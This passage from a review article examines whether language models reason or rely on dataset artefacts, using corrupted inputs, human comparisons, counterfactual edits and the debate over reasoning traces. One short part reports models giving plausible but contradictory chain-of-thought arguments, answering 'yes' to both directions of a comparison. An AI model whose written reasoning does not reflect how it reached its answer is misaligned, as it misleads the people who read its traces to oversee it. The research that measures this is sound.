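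The overall relation that Chen and colleagues report is less certain, because the interval for its strength just includes zero (−0.09 to 3.67). Their measure of recoverability is also questionable. For a sentence *s* and its shuffled version *t*, it is

log₂(*q*(*s*|*t*) / *p*(*s*)),

where *q*(*s*|*t*) is the probability that the reordering program gives to the original sentence, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of that sentence without any clue. If both probabilities were exact, the ratio would equal 1 divided by the total probability of all possible orders of those words. It would be high for any unusual set of words, even if several orders were equally plausible. The probability *q*(*s*|*t*) alone would be a better measure.

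A test that asks a model to restore the original exactly can also underestimate what the model can infer. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, no model restored more than about 31% of scrambled four-character expressions when it answered directly. Writing out its reasoning first raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 20% to 62%. The models also did better when each character had its own meaning, averaging 25% for simplified Chinese but 6% for Korean, where a character stands for a syllable and guessing would give about 4%. Experimenters should therefore let the model reason, and ask for the text's meaning as well as its original wording.

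It is harder to show that a model has inferred the missing text when that text is a whole question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a model answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It uses a second prompt to check whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. If the model had to guess the question before answering, it would be less likely to invent one to fit an answer it had already chosen.

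If models do infer the missing questions, more reasoning should help them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tested models on 400 legal questions with only the options shown, provides little evidence of this. Prompting one model to reason at length raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8%, a gain that could be due to chance. Of two models that reason by default, DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, which is about chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 52.4%. Reasoning is evidently not enough to answer these questions from the options alone. GPT-5.6 may have inferred more from the options or recognised more cues in them, but we can't determine which from its score alone.

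### How people do on the same problems

The most direct test of whether a damaged problem still contains enough information is to give it to people, but researchers often skip this. Talman and colleagues say sentences without nouns make very little sense to humans, but they did not test this claim. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) reports that models coped with scrambled stories on most of its tests. The researchers expected scrambling to disrupt people's performance but left the question open.

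In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested people as well as RoBERTa. They damaged NLI pairs in nine ways, such as shuffling the words, repeating one word many times or replacing the less important words with random ones. They told crowd workers to reconstruct the sentences as best they could. The workers labelled 35% of 450 damaged pairs correctly, compared with 77% of intact pairs. On MNLI, RoBERTa gave the expected label to about 72% of pairs damaged in the same nine ways.

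This is evidence against redundancy, but the 35% is an average over all nine kinds of damage, so we can infer little from it about shuffling in particular. Two of the nine replace the hypothesis with words copied from the premise, so the original label may no longer be right. For most kinds of damage, the 72% measures how often RoBERTa repeated its earlier answer, right or wrong, rather than its accuracy.

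In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues removed words from a question or hypothesis one at a time, starting with those least important to the model's answer, and stopped before that answer changed. They cut "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still picked the right phrase from the passage. They then gave people the original and shortened versions of 200 problems from each of three datasets.

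| Problems | People, original | People, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading questions (score for word overlap) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA, questions about images | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The models got all of these problems right only because Feng and colleagues chose problems the models could solve and kept the models' answers fixed. The comparison is therefore as unfair to people as the earlier one between RoBERTa and the two NLI experts.

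Averaged over the three SNLI labels, people's accuracy fell from 69% to 47%. They kept 38% of their above-chance accuracy, even though the corruption left most hypotheses with only one or two words.

If people can solve a damaged problem, then its answer can be inferred from what remains, but this doesn't show that the model inferred it. Artefacts become a more likely explanation if people fail, though the model might have learned relevant facts that they didn't know or used legitimate clues that they missed.

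In the 1990s, test designers had a similar argument about students. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions from the American college entrance exam without the passages. It concludes that the questions largely measure something other than reading comprehension. But students with higher verbal scores also did better without the passages, so answering the questions this way probably took some verbal skill.

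Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered reading questions without seeing the passages. According to Education Week (1994), the 350 high school students did better than chance but worse than students who had the passages. The strategies they mentioned most often were choosing answers consistent with the other questions and working out the missing passage's theme from the whole set of questions. These strategies also succeeded more often than the others.

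*The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply to critics, describes the critics' finding that features of the passages explained much of the variation in question difficulty, sometimes more than half, while features of the questions explained little. The two findings are compatible, because the passages can determine much of a test's difficulty even if good students can answer many of the questions without them.

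### A weak benchmark or a weak model?

A student who reconstructs a missing passage is reasoning, but the test still hasn't required the student to read. The same distinction applies to models, and Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) based their method on it in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They listed 12 skills that reading might require and, for each one, removed the information it depends on. For example, they shuffled the words to test whether questions require an understanding of word order.

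Researchers fine-tuned BERT-large on each of ten intact reading datasets, then tested it on damaged versions of the same datasets. On average, it kept 89% of its original score when they removed everything except content words, 79% when they shuffled the words within each sentence, and 95% when they shuffled the order of the sentences.

The researchers treat these results as evidence about the questions, not about BERT. If any model answers a question correctly without some information, the question doesn't require that information. If a model fails without it, another might still succeed, so one failure doesn't prove that the information is necessary. Neither result shows how BERT answers the intact question, where it may well use word order, so a small drop in accuracy is better evidence that the benchmark is weak than that the model is.

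Sugawara and colleagues also examined 20 questions from each of two datasets. BERT had answered all of these questions correctly in their original form. The table compares BERT's scores on the damaged versions with the share that people judged solvable. RACE consists of school exam questions with four answer options.

| Damage | SQuAD, people | SQuAD, BERT | RACE, people | RACE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
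| Only content words left | 100% | 87% | 95% | 90% |
| Words replaced by codes for their word class | 70% | 78% | 10% | 25% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 70% | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 40% | 53% | 30% | 75% |

People were scored more strictly than BERT, because a question counted as solvable for them only if they could find a good reason for the answer, while BERT also got credit for lucky guesses. If people had guessed whenever they found no good reason, their 30% on RACE's fully shuffled passages would rise to about 48%. BERT's 75% is still much higher, which suggests that it used cues people can't see. After the same adjustment, BERT's other two leads on RACE disappear or shrink to less than one question.

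Even the fully shuffled passages may be easier than they look. One RACE question asks what we can learn about a teacher named Chris Ulmer, and the correct answer is that he praises his students one by one. The shuffled passage still contains "admiration" and "individually", so a patient reader could probably guess the answer, although the researchers say the question appears unsolvable for humans after shuffling.

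They also looked for questions where people could restore the missing information and needed it for the answer. Such a question would still test the skill, because people would have to infer what the corruption removed. They found none, which is evidence against redundancy as the main explanation on these datasets. But they checked only 20 questions from each dataset, so up to about 14% of a dataset's questions could still be of this kind. People may also understand what a shuffled passage is about without being able to restore its sentences.

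For new benchmarks, Sugawara and colleagues suggest testing damaged questions on people first to identify what each question requires. They also suggest using fictional texts, so that a model can't answer from facts it has already learned about the world.

### Incomplete corruption

Sometimes the corruption is incomplete. Shuffling whole words left the pieces within rarer words in order, and some of the supposedly wrong answers in the reward experiments were right.

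Shuffling the text can even add a clue to the answer. To keep each answer in one piece, Sugawara and colleagues cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those. An answer of several words is then an intact phrase among fragments, and a model trained on such text could learn to look for it. This might explain why BERT did better with shuffled text on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text. It scored 66.8 when the researchers trained and tested it on text shuffled within sentences, compared with 63.6 on intact text.

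Researchers can check for leaks by inspecting a sample of the damaged data and by repeating the test with more thorough damage. Gupta and colleagues reshuffled each sentence until no neighbouring words remained together, and RoBERTa still gave 79% of MNLI examples the same label as before. Sinha and colleagues found that models such as RoBERTa still labelled about 66% of shuffled pairs correctly when very few neighbouring words had stayed together. Neighbouring words that stay together can therefore explain only a small part of the accuracy on shuffled NLI pairs.

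The distance between related words may also matter. Ravishankar and colleagues cite a study in which the brain's language network responded almost as strongly to shuffled sentences as to normal ones if related words stayed close together. When related words were far apart, the response fell to the level for a list of unconnected words.

### Pretraining, format and noise

There are three possible explanations if accuracy barely falls when researchers damage the training data. The first is that the model already had the ability and training only drew it out, as probably happened when some models improved with random rewards. The clearest check is to train a model from scratch on the same damaged data. If that is too expensive, researchers can compare the trained model with the original model given a good prompt, or choose a task that the original model can't do even with many attempts. If the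 model still learns the task from damaged data, pretraining is a less likely explanation.

A model may also learn how to lay out its answer or how much to write. Eight examples of incorrect addition were enough to prepare OLMo-2-1B for reinforcement learning, presumably because they showed it the answer format. To test this, researchers can keep the layout and length of the training examples but replace the content with filler. If the filler works as well as the damaged examples, the model needed only the layout and length. Calling these an artefact is misleading, because a format doesn't indicate which answer is right.

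Damage can also act as useful noise, as Talman and colleagues suggested when extra damaged copies of MNLI slightly improved BERT. This benefit can hide part of the harm. If an experiment deletes nouns, for example, researchers can test this explanation by deleting the same number of words at random from a training set of the same size. If random deletion improves accuracy while deleting nouns lowers it slightly, the nouns were more useful than the small drop suggests.

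### Misleading averages and floors

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when a model is reduced to guessing on the problems that depend on what the corruption removed. If 15% of the problems in a two-label benchmark depend on word order, and shuffling lowers accuracy only on these problems, from 100% to 50% (chance), the overall score falls by just 7.5 points. Mahowald and colleagues point out that this could explain why models trained on shuffled text seem to lose so little accuracy. Researchers should report accuracy on these problems separately, and should select them before seeing the model's answers.

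Measuring from the wrong floor can also make a large loss look small. In SQuAD v2.0, the passage doesn't contain the answer to about half of the questions. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted all the words of the questions, BERT predicted "no answer" every time and still scored 50.1. It scored 81.9 on intact text and 52.4 when they shuffled all the words in the passage. After shuffling, BERT kept 64% of its score measured from zero, but only 7% measured from the 50.1 floor.

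The averages over the ten datasets are also simple ratios, so they overstate how much of its performance BERT kept. The remedy is to try several trivial strategies, such as always giving the same answer or leaving the input empty, and use the best score as the floor. When reasoning traces are corrupted, the comparison should include a model trained without traces. On iGSM, that model did better than the one trained on swapped traces.

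### How much should a small drop change our minds?

We can estimate the weight of the evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the result. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that we consider artefacts and reasoning from redundant input equally likely at first. Shuffling the words then causes only a small drop, which we would expect with probability 0.9 if the model uses artefacts and 0.5 if it reasons. The odds become

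1 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8,

so the probability of artefacts rises from 50% to only 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%.

Shuffling the words again would add very little, because redundancy that kept accuracy high the first time would probably do so again. A better second test is to swap hypotheses among NLI pairs with the same label, as in the made-up dataset, because this removes the relation between premise and hypothesis, which nobody can infer from what remains. Suppose that a small drop now has probability 0.8 if the model uses artefacts and 0.1 if it reasons. The first probability is below 1 because some artefacts may involve both sentences, and the second is above 0 because a model that reasons might still fall back on cues.

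| Result | Probability if artefacts | Probability if reasoning | Updated probability of artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words, small drop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Then exchanged hypotheses, small drop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Or exchanged hypotheses, large drop | 0.2 | 0.9 | 29% |

The second test is more informative because the two explanations predict different results for it. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two tests' results are independent under each explanation. If the tests share a flaw, such as a faulty scoring program, the true probability will be closer to 50%.

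The calculation also assumes only two possible explanations. Suppose that a third, incomplete corruption, was initially as likely as each of the others and would cause a small drop with probability 0.95. After the shuffling test alone, the probability of artefacts is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.95), or 38%. Reading a sample of the corrupted data usually takes less work than running a second experiment, so it makes sense to do that first.

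## If accuracy falls sharply, was the model reasoning?

A large drop in accuracy is as easy to misread as a small one. A model that reasons should lose accuracy when corruption removes the information it needs, but so should many models that don't reason.

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. His accuracy collapsed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with the questioner out of sight. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Hans had been reading unconscious signals in the questioner's face.

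Pfungst could interpret Clever Hans's failure because seeing the questioner's face isn't necessary for doing a sum. Most corruption tests on language models are harder to interpret. Removing the premise from an NLI pair takes away both the information a reader needs and any artefact that involves the premise, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which of them the model was using.

### Artefacts that need both sentences

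*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows how such artefacts can escape detection, using two altered versions of SNLI. The first contains three copies of every pair, each with a different label and with the premise replaced by the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors", for example, appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A model that sees only hypotheses can't beat chance, because the same input has three different labels, while a model that also sees the premise can read the label there.

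A premise-only baseline would expose this trick at once, so in the second version they split the label between the two sentences by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, in these combinations.

| Label | Premise code + hypothesis code |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one code word alone provides no information about the label, but the two together determine it. A model can therefore label every pair correctly without understanding the sentences.

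The hypotheses in this version still contain SNLI's usual give-away words, so Feng and colleagues also describe a dataset of only the nine code pairs, on which both partial-input baselines score at chance. If a model scored 100% on this dataset, removing the premises would cut its accuracy to a third, the largest possible drop, even though the dataset contains nothing to reason about.

Exchanging hypotheses among pairs with the same label would not help either. That test separated the relation-user from the cue-user in the made-up dataset because the cue was in one sentence. With the code words, an entailment premise marked A would receive a hypothesis marked B, D or F with equal probability, and only B would still stand for entailment, so accuracy would again fall to a third. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a large drop on this test had an assumed probability of 0.2 if the model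 uses artefacts, which lowered the probability of artefacts from 64% to 29%. For artefacts like the code words, a large drop is about as likely as it is for reasoning, so the probability of artefacts would stay at 64%.

Real datasets don't contain planted code words, but Feng and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in the original SNLI. BERT scored 88.28% with both sentences, 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. The gain from adding the noun equals 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers often call the "hard" examples.

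In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples also paired a child and a camera with a hypothesis about crying. Feng and colleagues argue that the extra word is an artefact because it looks useless to people, but this is debatable, since people tend to smile for cameras. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys, so a sensible reader might well guess "entailment". Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from reasonable guesses rather than artefacts, but a hypothesis-only baseline would have missed them in either case.

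A failed baseline rules out only the pattern it tested for. For example, the multiple-choice dataset SWAG uses wrong answers chosen because they fooled a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers, but BERT, which saw the full input, solved it easily. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such methods, accepts that near-chance accuracy on partial input doesn't guarantee data free of cues. Researchers also can't test for every possible shortcut. As Feng and colleagues point out, anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. Anyone who calls a dataset clean should therefore say which baselines failed on it, and with which models.

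### Other causes of a large drop

Sometimes the corruption removes the artefact itself. If we delete the cue word from the made-up dataset, the cue-user falls from 80% to 50% while the relation-user stays at 100%, so only the model that wasn't reasoning loses accuracy. The large ANLI drop was similarly ambiguous, because deleting nouns from long passages can remove cues as well as meaning. Researchers can separate the two by changing only the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

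Accuracy can also collapse when the test problems are unlike anything in training, even if nothing is missing from them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the traces of A* searches through complicated mazes. The model failed on grids whose start and goal were in open space, often writing until it reached its length limit, although A* needs very few steps on such grids. The failure suggests that the model hadn't learned A* as a general procedure, but it doesn't show which information the model used in ordinary mazes.

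Retraining on the damaged data is one check for distribution shift. Another is to change the form of a problem while preserving all its content. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) transforms the text of mathematics problems by a fixed rule and tells the model how to decode it. Any loss of accuracy must come from the unfamiliar form or the extra work of decoding.

Corrupted training data can also damage the model. One sign is accuracy below that of the untrained model. When Li and colleagues randomised every digit in their traces, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 2.7%. Another sign is failure to finish an answer. The iGSM models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on heavily shuffled traces show both signs. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained with every sentence shuffled scored 1.8%, while always answering zero would score about 15%.

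Such scores can't measure how much a model needs correct steps. Researchers should report how many answers were complete and the accuracy among those, although the complete answers will tend to be on easier problems. If the answers are complete and accuracy is far below chance, the model is probably following something that now leads to the wrong answer.

### Changing the right answer

A damaged problem often no longer has a right answer, so researchers can learn more by editing a problem so that its right answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes with it. As a control, they should make similar edits that leave the right answer the same.

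In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) ran a strong test of this kind on ProsQA, where each problem describes a network of one-way links in ordinary sentences and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. The researchers changed a single link so that the other candidate became the right answer, and a search program confirmed the change. This worked for 405 of 500 test problems. In the rest, more than one path led to the answer, so changing one link wasn't enough.

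They compared four ways of training the small model GPT-2. One used written reasoning steps and another used answers alone. The other two, COCONUT and CODI, train a model to reason in its internal states instead of in words. The table shows how often each trained model switched to the new right answer on problems it had solved before the edit.

| Training | Switched to the new answer |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
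| COCONUT | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Answers alone | 0.3% |

COCONUT had the highest accuracy of the four on the original problems. During one part of its training, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, which means the model was getting worse at using the links that determined the answer.

On the same 345 problems, late in training, the model's accuracy was 96.81% after edits that preserved the answer and 20.87% after edits that changed it. This 76-point drop is evidence against reasoning. The edits that preserved the answer serve as a control, and the high accuracy on them rules out confusion from editing alone. Guessing between the old and new answers would have given about 50% accuracy on the changed problems, but the model mostly gave the old answer.

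Jin and colleagues also replaced all the internal reasoning states with random noise of the same size. In Llama-1B, a larger model trained with COCONUT, this changed 4.75% of answers at the first check and none at the end of training, so the trained model's answers evidently didn't depend on what those states contained.

Replacing a model's internal reasoning states can mislead in the same way as corrupting its inputs. In the Llama model trained with CODI, replacing the states with noise changed 1.4% of answers and replacing them with average values changed 0.39%, but replacing them with zeros changed 36.91%, perhaps because zeros are unlike anything the network normally encounters. The pattern also depends on the task. For GPT-2 models trained with COCONUT on GSM8K, sensitivity to noise fell during training when the problems offered two possible answers but rose when the model had to produce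 the number itself. These results therefore don't show that internal reasoning states are useless in general, and both models are very small by current standards.

Much larger models also have trouble when a familiar problem gets a new answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People scored higher on the altered versions, with 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

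Memorisation probably explains much of this. Models shown the first 40% of each riddle could reproduce up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. However, the models answered with extended reasoning switched off and gave only a one-sentence explanation, so the test doesn't measure how well they can do when they think at length.

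Reversing a comparison is an even simpler edit. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that models sometimes answer "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some models but 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning.

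### Keeping the right answer the same

A model that reasons should also ignore changes that don't matter. In a 2024 test, adding one irrelevant clause to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which starts from 100 of the same problems, finds that stronger models now handle most changes of format and wording.

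Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems, for example by changing "left of" to "right of", and used a solver to keep only edits that preserved the answer. On one set of problems, Gemma3-27B scored 81.2% before editing and 82.1% after two edits, but only because switches from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancelled out. The paper therefore reports a flip rate, the share of problems on which the model's answer switches in either direction. If 10 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 10 others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged but the flip rate is 20%.

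Some answers would flip without any edit if the model samples its answers at random, so the flip rate should be compared with a baseline from repeated runs on the original problem. The accuracy figures also understate the effect of editing, because Thatikonda and colleagues counted the model's answer to the original version when a problem had no second valid edit.

### Longer problems, valid steps and internal evidence

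Artefacts often stop working outside the conditions in which the model learned them, so success on problems longer than those in training is further evidence of reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues' clean iGSM model, for example, solved 58.0% of problems with 23 operations after training on problems with at most 15. Failure on longer problems is harder to interpret, because a model might have learned the method and still lose track of the steps or run out of space. Mitchell similarly distinguishes performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do.

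Checkable steps are evidence of reasoning because a long valid derivation is hard to produce by luck. But neither a valid trace nor a plan found by a probe proves that the model used it to reach the answer. Proving that requires an intervention, such as replacing the model's internal representation of one quantity with that of another. If the model uses that representation, its answer should change to the one that follows from the new quantity. This is like changing a fact in the problem, and it is more convincing than adding noise, which may just disrupt the model.

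The evidence is strongest when these methods agree on the same model and the same problems. For instance, when researchers asked for a different quantity in the same iGSM problems, most correct solutions still contained only the necessary steps, as one would expect if the plan they had found with probes was real.

### Should we read traces as thinking?

Kambhampati and colleagues answer no in a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They accept that traces improve accuracy and do not object to studying how traces help the model, but they reject the assumption that a person can read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Their evidence includes the swapped maze traces and a study in which traces made people more likely to trust an answer whether or not it was right.

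They suggest that a trace may instead work like a useful addition to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *PA* the added text, all that training requires is

P(the model solves *T*, given *T* + *PA*) > P(the model solves *T*, given *T* alone).

*PA* can meet this condition without making sense to a person. A correct derivation could meet it too, so the formula doesn't rule out traces that really are reasoning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati hypothesizes more specifically that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and compares a trace to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

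The iGSM results count against the stronger versions of this view, because swapped traces gave no benefit and correct traces helped most on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, reach a narrower and better-supported conclusion that the meaning of traces seems to matter for generalisation, though a useful trace need not be a correct derivation that people can follow.

Researchers on the other side, such as Ye and colleagues in their work on iGSM, take generalisation and internal probes as signs of learned reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. It can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found, so this is much stronger evidence of ability than a benchmark score. It is weaker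 evidence about the trace, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary instead of the original text, and a proof can be correct however the model arrived at it.

The two sides also disagree about what a sharp drop means. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. Kambhampati thinks this was as far as training had extended the models' ability to follow steps. Bubeck says the result came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Testing current models on the same puzzles would show whether the limit has moved, but a higher limit would fit both accounts.

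Others think the choice between reasoning and pattern matching is a false one. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes a spectrum between the two and argues that a model's place on it depends on the structure of its training data. The model can follow precise steps where the data makes the next step clear, but falls back on statistical patterns where it is ambiguous. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also handle everyday problems about cause and effect mostly by matching patterns, because this method suits such problems. That may be right, but the riddles suggest that people and models don't always match the same patterns.

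Højer (2025) is more sceptical, arguing in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that common definitions of reasoning don't fit how language models work. On this view, a model is a fixed rule that turns a limited stretch of text into probabilities for the next token, and output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities. But this description covers only inputs and outputs, so a program that carried out each step of a logical proof could also fit it.

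Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not we call that reasoning. Researchers can test for this reliability without agreeing on a definition of reasoning. When the right answer to a ProsQA problem changed, the model trained with written steps changed its answer to match nearly three quarters of the time, so it had learned to use the links, but not reliably.
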